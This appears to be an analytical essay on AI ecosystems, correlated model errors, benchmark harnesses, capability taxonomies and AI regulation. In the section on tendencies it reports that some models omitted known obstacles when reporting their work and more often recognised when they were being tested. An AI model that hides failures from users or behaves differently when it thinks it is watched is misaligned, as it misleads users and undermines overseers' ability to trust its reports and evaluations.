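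In his 2016 essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs", the writer Gwern Branwen had already questioned whether agents would remain optional. He argued that a company that lets its system act directly will be faster and have lower costs, because a tool that only advises has to wait for a person to act. He also argued that agents would become more capable, because a system that chooses which data to collect and which calculations to run can learn more from the same resources.

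Recent usage data supports Branwen's argument. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of requests and replies on the marketplace OpenRouter. Models designed for multi-step reasoning handled a negligible share of tokens in early 2025 and more than half by the end of the year. Requests in which the model called a tool also became more common. Both trends are what one would expect if customers were giving models longer pieces of work, though neither measures the use of agents directly, since a reasoning model can simply answer a question.

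Drexler correctly forecast that developers would train models centrally and that customers would mostly use versions whose parameters stay fixed. He was wrong to expect a specialised system behind each language service, because one model now supplies hundreds of them. His forecast fits better in fields where a language model cannot do the main task.

### Four candidates for a separate ecosystem

| Field | What it has of its own | What it shares with language models |
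|---|---|---|
| Biological models | Protein and DNA databases, base models, prediction contests | Training methods, chips, some developers |
| Weather models | Weather records, base models, forecast scores, public weather services as buyers | Network designs, chips, several developers |
| Robotics | Recordings of robot movements, physical trials, machine-safety rules | Often the base model |
| Advertising and recommendation | Records of clicks and purchases, live experiments, advertisers as buyers | Developers, chips and, increasingly, base models |

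Biological models learn from public collections such as the Protein Data Bank, which holds protein structures that laboratories have measured. ESM, a family of protein models that began at Meta, borrows its training method from language models. The developers hide some amino acids in a protein and train the network to predict them. But a better chatbot does not make ESM's predictions more accurate, because the two share no parameters and almost no data. The main buyers of biological models are drug companies, which medicines regulators oversee. Biological models and general-purpose models mostly share methods and developers. Google DeepMind, for example, develops both Gemini and AlphaFold.

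Weather forecasting is the most separate of the four. Most AI weather models were trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940 produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The centre also produces the conventional forecast that AI developers try to beat, and in February 2025 it began running its own AI model alongside the conventional one. The language-model industry has no public body that is at once its main supplier of data, its standard of comparison and a competitor. But Google, Microsoft, Huawei and Nvidia have all built weather models, so much of the research depends on the budgets of companies that also develop language models.

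Robotics is much less separate. The robot policy OpenVLA is based on Meta's language model Llama 2, and Google built Gemini Robotics on Gemini 2.0. A better language model can therefore directly improve how well a robot follows instructions. Robotics still needs its own data, because the web already holds billions of pages of text but people have to record robots doing tasks such as folding a shirt. Factories also need machines that meet safety standards. Robotics looks like part of the language-model ecosystem, apart from single-task policies that developers train from scratch.

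Advertising and recommendation may be the largest of the four commercially. Meta earned more than $160 billion from advertising in 2024, and it relies on AI to choose which posts and adverts people see. Each large platform trains its models on private records of its users' behaviour and tests them on those users, so outsiders can rarely compare one platform's models with another's. Each platform is therefore a closed ecosystem. The field also has its own rules, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to offer a version of their recommendations that does not use profiling. The technical separation may be weakening, though. In 2025, Google researchers described PLUM, a method that adapts Gemini models to recommend YouTube videos.

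Tool calls can connect all these fields to language models, but that doesn't make the fields dependent on the models. AlphaFold 3, for example, would work just as well without a chatbot to run it.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

For openly available models, public records show which models descend from which. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download. It built family trees by linking each derived model to its "parent".

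Some family trees of models continue for almost 40 generations. Another starts with a version of IBM's Granite 3.1, which has 146 descendants. Of its 18 direct children, 13 are quantised copies, which store the parameters less precisely to save memory. A quantised copy does the same tasks as its parent, so a large family may contain few specialised models.

Fine-tuned models tend to become narrower, at least in their descriptions. Base models often list many languages, whereas their descendants usually list one or a few, most often English. The listed task also changed between parent and child in 23% of cases. Models made from the same parent resembled one another more than they resembled the parent. Random changes would make them less like one another than like the parent, since each would change in its own way. Developers therefore seem to be making similar changes independently, perhaps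 because they have similar customers or use the same software.

Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance from labels and documentation, not from parameters or test results. If a developer lists only English, the model's French may still be intact. The records also miss some relationships. Two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5, for example, count as unrelated because each has its own entry as a base model.

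Downloads are only a rough measure of how much people use derived models, because software can download the same model repeatedly. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), fine-tuned models accounted for 21% of downloads on Hugging Face, models with further pretraining for 16%, and quantised models for 4%. The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data was a small specialised one that detects explicit images.

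Hugging Face has much less information about products that use closed models. MedGemma's descent from Gemma 3 is public because Google released both models. Harvey, an assistant for lawyers, started with OpenAI's models and added models from Anthropic and Google in 2025, but no family tree records this. Configured systems like Harvey can switch base models within days, so they depend less on any one supplier than adapted models do, but they still depend on general-purpose models as a group.

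### What people use on OpenRouter

Aubakirova and colleagues, at OpenRouter and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that users favour different developers for different tasks. Programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% late in the year, and for most of the period Anthropic received over 60% of the spending on it. Open-weight models reached about a third of all tokens. Just over half of their use was roleplay, such as interactive stories and conversations with invented characters, and another 15–20% was programming.

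These differences have not produced separate sets of base models. Storytellers and programmers both use DeepSeek's and Qwen's models. Some developers offer versions for coding, such as Qwen3 Coder, but these belong to the same families as general-purpose models and compete with them for customers.

On OpenRouter, small models (those with fewer than 15 billion parameters) lost share among open-weight models even as the number of small models grew. This is only weak evidence against a thriving market in small specialists, because companies often run small models on their own computers, where OpenRouter has no record of them.

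The rankings have since changed completely. *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026), an analysis by the French business news site JDN, shows monthly use rising from about 21 trillion tokens in September 2025 to more than 380 trillion in August 2026. DeepSeek had the largest share over the year, at 16.8%, and Anthropic had the largest of any Western developer, at 12.1%. In the week of 5–11 October 2026, five Chinese models handled 47.9% of tokens, according to Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that by late November, two DeepSeek models had ranked first and second for five weeks in a row.

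The new leaders are also general-purpose models, so the change is between suppliers, not from general to specialised AI. JDN warns that OpenRouter is far from the whole market, because many companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. OpenRouter's data also leave out AI that companies run themselves, as do the records that Demirer and colleagues studied. A ranking by tokens would therefore show general-purpose language models dominating even if every other field used only specialised systems.

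### Room for specialists at the edges

In 1985, after studying American newspapers, Glenn Carroll proposed a theory of when large generalists leave room for specialists, which he called resource partitioning. The theory is part of organisational ecology, a branch of sociology that studies how types of organisation grow and die out.

Suppose a city has three general newspapers, one of which also covers the port and another the theatre. All three want the largest group of readers, who like a mixture of news and sport, because a bigger circulation spreads the fixed costs of reporting and printing. The largest paper eventually drives the other two out of business. It takes most of their readers but adds little about ships or plays, which would bore its main audience. A small shipping weekly and a theatre magazine can now survive on the readers left over. The theory therefore predicts more specialists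 as the generalists become fewer and larger. Carroll and Anand Swaminathan later used it to explain why small breweries multiplied in the United States while a few large brewers dominated ordinary beer.

Language models fit the first part of this story, because pretraining has large fixed costs, but they fit the second part badly. A newspaper has one front page for all its readers, whereas a language model can give a lawyer and a theatre critic different answers, so serving the lawyer doesn't make it less attractive to the critic. A general-purpose model can therefore serve much of what would be the edge of a newspaper market.

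Some niches remain, including proteins and weather, because language models are poorly suited to the data. Roleplay is also a niche, and Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open-weight models are popular for it partly because they have fewer content filters. Closed models' share of roleplay fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% late in the year. A developer that sells to banks and schools may not want a reputation for explicit stories, just as a mass-market brewer finds it hard to pass as a craft brewery. But the people who switched to open-weight models mostly chose other general-purpose models, so this niche supports different suppliers more than different kinds of AI.

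OpenRouter's figures also don't show the steady concentration that the theory assumes. Two DeepSeek models had more than half of open-weight use in late 2024, but a year later no open-weight model had more than about a quarter. Carroll's specialists also serve customers whom the generalists neglect, whereas a company that makes a legal assistant buys the product's most important component from a generalist. Resource partitioning is therefore a reasonable account of purpose-built models for science, but adapted models and configured systems better fit Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory, in which specialised products and general-purpose technology make each other more valuable.

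### Shared mistakes

When many products rely on the same base model, they can fail together. Suppose three AI medical assistants each give a wrong answer to one question in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three are wrong on only one question in a thousand. If they run on the same model and make the same mistakes, all three are wrong on one in ten, and consulting a second assistant doesn't help a doctor catch the first one's mistakes.

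Using different base models only partly prevents systems from sharing mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed.

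*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even higher figure, 87%, on questions about Colombian law. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote can't identify which one.

Demirer and colleagues found that most firms concentrate their use on one model. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that OpenRouter accounts send, on average, about 79% of their tokens to the model they use most. Having hundreds of models to choose from therefore gives an individual product little protection.

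Shared algorithms can cause harm even without a breakdown. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed this for hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In an invented example, two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is outstanding, and a coin toss decides which firm chooses first. A computer program ranks the outstanding applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. Human recruiters are less accurate, at 50%, 30% and 20%, but each judges independently.

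| Methods used | Each firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant |
|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 41.25% |
| One uses the program, the other a recruiter | 47.5% with the program, 38% with the recruiter |
| Both use the program | 40% |

Each firm hires better with the program, whether or not its rival uses it. But when both use it, both hire slightly worse than if they had kept their recruiters. If the program underrates an outstanding applicant, the second firm repeats the first firm's mistake, whereas a separate recruiter might correct it.

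A related worry is systemic exclusion, where every employer rejects the same person. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank real CVs for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen at random, 0.3% would have got none (0.75²⁰), and if they had all used the same ranking, 75% would have got none. But some of the excluded applicants were probably unsuited to the job, and careful human recruiters would have rejected them everywhere too.

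Other researchers think the danger is exaggerated. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture raises the risk of systemic exclusion, although Raghavan co-wrote the paper that made the problem well known. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on how much total welfare can fall in one model of a hiring market, and concludes that the risk there is not grave. In the invented example, too, the firms lose only 1.25 percentage points. But even when the average loss is small, a good applicant whom every firm's software underrates can suffer a serious one.

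Separate ecosystems limit how far a fault can spread. A flaw in Llama 2 could affect chatbots and the robots that use OpenVLA, but not GraphCast, which contains no language model. However, systems within one ecosystem can still share a weakness. Most AI weather models are trained on the ERA5 dataset, so if its records of a region are poor, forecasts from rival companies may all be wrong there in the same way.

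## What capability taxonomies leave out

Capability taxonomies usually leave out the software around a model. Products that run on the same base model share many of its mistakes but can perform very differently, because each adds its own instructions, tools and memory. Most taxonomies also leave out how a system tends to behave, what its abilities make possible in combination, how soon the taxonomy will be out of date, and which uses spread first.

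### The harness around the model

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. There are no instructions, so a system has to explore, work out the goal and rules, and plan its moves. People can solve all of the games. Scores depend on how many actions a system needs compared with people, so solving a game inefficiently earns less than full marks.

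In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both results on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9%. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and replaces earlier parts of long conversations with a summary, a process called "compaction".

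| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The headline scores come from different effort settings. When the setting was the same, the harness made a difference of 36 points at maximum effort and 45 points at high effort. Astra scored higher at the lowest setting with the Provider Adapter than at the highest setting with the Standard harness, and the run cost less.

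OpenAI had explained the likely cause in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It found that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra later showed an even larger effect.

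The Standard score is the right one for comparing models, because every model works under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter score is a better guide to what a customer can get from Astra with OpenAI's own features. Many news reports compared Astra's Provider Adapter score of 99.9% with Sol's Standard score of 7.8%. TNW had made the same mistake before it published *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which gives the fair comparison as 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol.

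A harness can also contain people's knowledge of a particular task. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a hand-made harness on a game the harness's builders knew, but the same model scored 0% on an unfamiliar one. The Provider Adapter manages context but supplies no game-specific strategies, so Astra's result is much better evidence of general ability. Taxonomy entries would be more useful if they included the harness, the effort setting, the cost, and whether anyone had built the harness for that task.

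### Speed, creativity and tendencies

Burnell and colleagues say their ten faculties do not cover speed, creativity, propensities (what a system tends to do), or performance in the actual job. They keep speed separate because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but it can still determine whether an ability is useful. For example, a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours.

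Burnell and colleagues leave creativity out of their taxonomy because it is hard to measure objectively. Researchers often define a creative output as one that is both new and good, but people disagree about what is good, especially when the output is unlike anything before it. Burnell and colleagues would instead test related abilities, such as switching between ways of thinking. The OECD, by contrast, gave creativity its own scale, which led to the questionable rating for AlphaZero.

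Tendencies matter most for trust. Suppose two coding assistants each finish nine parts of a program and fail at the tenth. One reports the failure, and the other says the job is done. A test that counts finished parts gives them the same score, but only the second assistant's user is likely to release broken software. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes a real example from the system card for OpenAI's November 2026 models, which were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra.

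OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was in a test. This is a bigger problem for measuring tendencies than for measuring capabilities, because a system that solves a hard problem in a test can solve it whether or not it recognised the test, but one that reports its failures honestly in a test may still hide them in ordinary use.

### Reliability

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, shows how much reliability matters. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, then estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. In November 2025 it put this at 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At an 80% success rate, the estimates fell to 27 minutes for Claude and 32 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Claude therefore went from well ahead to slightly behind, although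 the estimates are too uncertain for the small difference at 80% to mean much.

METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵝ)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls. The two estimates for Claude give a β of about 0.58. If the curve holds, Claude would succeed 90% of the time only on tasks that take a skilled person about 7 minutes. Someone who can check the work and try again may care most about the 50% figure, but a business that acts on every answer needs a much higher success rate.

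An average score can hide inconsistency. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions about spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. Its average score could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always failed the other questions, to 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five. ARC-AGI-3 scores are less informative about consistency because ARC Prize publishes a single run.

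GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports complaints that it interrupts long jobs with strange questions and repeats steps. The complaints are second-hand, and nobody has shown how common the faults are. Even so, a perfect score on short, self-contained games is weak evidence of how well a model would handle a week of office work.

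### Abilities in combination

Abilities that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Suppose a telephone fraud has three steps: researching the victim's family, imitating a relative's voice, and keeping up a convincing conversation. A system that manages the first two 90% of the time and the third 10% of the time completes the fraud in about 8% of attempts (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1). If its conversation improves to 90%, it succeeds in about 73%. Perfecting the research instead would raise the rate only to 9%. A taxonomy would record the improvement in conversation as ordinary progress in one category.

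Burnell and colleagues include two composite faculties, which cover some combinations. But ten faculties can form 1,013 groups of two or more, too many for evaluators to test. It is more practical to start with a serious harm and work out which capabilities it requires.

An attacker planning to use biological weapons needs knowledge, materials, laboratory equipment and time, and existing safeguards rely on those needs. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, call such a sequence of requirements a "risk chain". AI could merge several stages into one, reveal ways around controlled materials, or make the work faster and cheaper. Wang and colleagues advise regulators to identify the obstacles at each stage, find out which laws depend on them, and then ask which obstacles AI weakens. They think the physical obstacles probably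 remain even where AI makes information easier to get.

Restricting each system to one task would not remove the danger, because a criminal can combine a voice generator from one company with a chatbot from another. Risk chains therefore have to include specialised systems as well as general-purpose models.

### Abilities that appear later

A list of what AI can do now is also a poor guide to what it will be able to do later. Michael Dickens argues in *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026), on his blog Philosophical Multicore, that people expect AI to improve at what it already does but not to learn anything new. He points out that in 2021 AI could write only short pieces of code and could not do arithmetic reliably. By 2026 it was writing software on its own and settling old mathematical conjectures, though mostly by finding counterexamples. He is sceptical of multi-year projects that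 rely on AI for one job and assume people will still have to do another.

ARC-AGI-3 seems to support him. Every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic above 97%. Harnesses may account for some of that rise, but even with the Standard harness, Astra reached 62.7% in six months.

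The same results show that only some of the most powerful AI models had acquired the ability. Inkling 2 Small, a November model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek's October model scored 5.81%.

Dickens also chose his examples in hindsight, and all of them involve work on a computer. A fairer test would list things AI could not do in 2021 and count how many it has since learned. Storing long-term memories, on which GPT-5 still scored zero, would count as a failure for much of that period. Dickens says he would not be surprised if robot electricians outperformed the best human ones by 2029, but progress in code and mathematics is weak evidence that robots will be able to wire a house.

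Whether an ability counts as new also depends on how finely the taxonomy divides abilities. When AI models learned arithmetic, it was a new ability in a taxonomy that listed arithmetic separately, but only an improvement in one with a single entry for reasoning. Broad categories go out of date more slowly because they don't distinguish the abilities within them.

Dickens deliberately doesn't predict which skills AI will gain, or in what order. His claim is good advice against planning around today's weaknesses, but it gives little help in choosing what to plan for. One of his examples is that "LLM whisperers", who knew how to word requests to get the best out of a language model, lost their advantage within a couple of years. Clever wording may matter less now, but two software settings still tripled a leading model's score in July 2026.

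A taxonomy would stay useful for longer if every rating had a date and a scheduled retest. If it also included earlier ratings, readers could tell a weakness that has lasted five years from one that is disappearing.

### Which uses come first

Even a complete and current list of abilities would not settle how AI will change society, because people do not adopt every use at once. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that the order matters, since early changes affect who has power and what tools people have when later changes arrive. It describes three possible paths:

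- **Silent intelligence explosion:** AI has modest effects until a breakthrough lets it improve itself very quickly. Extremely advanced AI then arrives in a world with much the same institutions as today's.
- **Turbocharged economy:** AI takes on larger and larger tasks across many industries. The economy and research speed up, some people become very rich and many lose their jobs, all before an intelligence explosion begins.
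- **Epistemics first:** AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. They may understand their situation much better, or AI may mislead them on a large scale.

These paths need different preparations. On the silent path, Forethought would prioritise automating safety research and preparing for a coordinated slowdown. On the economic path, it would work on legal frameworks for AI agents and keeping power balanced. If epistemic changes come first, it would develop ways to measure which AI tools deserve trust.

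Many people who work on AI risk plan mainly for the silent path. Forethought thinks this rests on two assumptions. The first is that AGI will arrive too soon for other uses of AI to change much beforehand. Forethought replies that existing AI already seems close to enabling important changes, that technology rarely advances in large jumps, and that people can adopt a tool quickly once it is good enough. The second is that early work has unusual influence on the silent path because few other people would be paying attention. Forethought replies that the other paths offer influence too, and that in practice people are often badly placed to help if an explosion comes without warning. Still, it does not think that focusing on the silent path is clearly wrong.

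The replies are reasonable but rely on general patterns, and Forethought says it is more confident that the question matters than in its tentative answers. We cannot identify the path from AI's abilities alone. AI can already persuade people better than experts can in text and match very good forecasters on short-range questions, abilities that the epistemic path would need. But some Germans were less willing to join a deliberation with an AI facilitator, which suggests that adoption may lag behind ability.

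Forethought also suggests that funders could change the order by investing in some technologies before others. This should be easier with specialised models, since money spent on a weather forecasting model does little to improve AI hacking. General-purpose models tend to improve at many things together, so influencing the order would depend more on which products people build and adopt.

### Rules for uses

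Lawmakers also need to classify AI. Wang and colleagues find four differences between task-specific and general-purpose AI that matter to regulators. They define task-specific AI as purpose-built models that predict a particular outcome. Fine-tuned general-purpose models still count as general-purpose under their definition, so most adapted models do too.

A task-specific system has a clear purpose. Software for hiring, lending and choosing tenants raises similar questions about discrimination and explanation, so one set of rules can cover all three. A general-purpose model may write children's stories, legal documents and computer code, each with its own risks. These uses share only technical features, such as the model's size. Wang and colleagues say that rules based on such features are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

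General-purpose models are also harder to evaluate. An auditor can compare a credit model's predictions for a defined group of borrowers with what they repaid, and another auditor can repeat the check. No such test covers everything a general-purpose model might do, and fine-tuning or new instructions can change the results. This is a serious problem for lawmakers. For example, a rule for models that score above 80% on ARC-AGI-3 would have applied to Astra with one harness but not with the other.

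General-purpose AI also raises issues in more areas of law. Models that generate text, images or audio can reproduce copyrighted work, defame someone or imitate a voice for fraud, and some may help people build weapons. Copyright lawyers and weapons inspectors share little expertise, so a single AI policy is unlikely to suit both fields.

Finally, responsibility for a general-purpose model is spread across more companies than responsibility for a specialised one. A bank that commissions a credit model usually works with the developer, and both know what the model is for. A general-purpose model may pass from its developer to a company that fine-tunes it, another that builds it into a product, and a third that uses the product. Courts usually limit liability to harm that a company could foresee, and the original developer cannot foresee many of the model's uses. Fine-tuning also makes it hard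 to establish whose work caused a fault.

These differences fit software that makes decisions about people better than they fit scientific models such as AlphaFold, whose predictions have many uses.

Wang and colleagues advise lawmakers to regulate how AI is used and the consequences in most cases. A ban on discriminatory hiring, for example, applies whether an employer uses a small purpose-built model or a configured chatbot, so nobody has to classify the AI. Rules about technology are also easier to avoid. When the European Union regulated crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random genetic changes and may be just as risky. A limit on training compute can miss a misinformation bot trained with little compute and cover a harmless climate model. The EU's guidelines avoid the second mistake by also considering the type of output.

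### Rules for models

The case for regulating models is strongest where rules on use would come too late or apply to people who would ignore them. Someone planning a biological attack will not obey a law against it, and punishment afterwards cannot undo the deaths. The developer is a known company that can test the model and add safeguards before release. Wang and colleagues compare this with nuclear safety, where governments control materials and facilities in advance because the damage from an accident may be irreversible.

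Model rules are also practical because there are few leading developers, and regulators can check training compute more easily than they can inspect thousands of products. If a hundred hospitals use assistants based on two models, correcting a fault in those models can protect patients in all hundred. Regulating each hospital separately would take far longer and might miss the shared cause.

Wang and colleagues accept rules on models under three conditions: rules on use are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. One candidate is requiring image generators to block sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users can make and spread such images faster than anyone can remove them. These conditions seem sensible, but good evidence is hard to get for a catastrophe that has never happened,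 so lawmakers would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

### What people would lose without taxonomies

A company could respond to these omissions by giving up on categories and testing each product on its own job. Burnell and colleagues agree that tests of separate abilities can't replace such trials, but they think the tests complement them because they can help explain failures. For example, a trial on a hospital ward might show that an AI assistant overlooked an allergy in a long medical record, and separate tests of attention, memory and medical knowledge could help show what to fix. They admit, however, that researchers still need to establish how a weakness in each ability affects real work.

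Categories also help evaluators see which abilities nobody has tested. Without a list that includes metacognition and attention, evaluators could keep adding mathematics and coding benchmarks, which are easy to mark, and never notice that those two abilities were untested. A shared list also makes it harder for a developer to claim general progress from a few favourable results.

Safety rules also depend on named capabilities. OpenAI's assessment of the GPT-6.2 models has separate thresholds for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, and the company links its safeguards to them. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the "High" threshold for self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol did not, a difference that a single overall score would hide. Wang and colleagues also mention a proposal for governments to agree in advance how they will respond if AI gains particular capabilities.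 Both approaches require people to agree first on what those capabilities are. Without such categories, lawmakers would have little except model size and training compute on which to base regulation.
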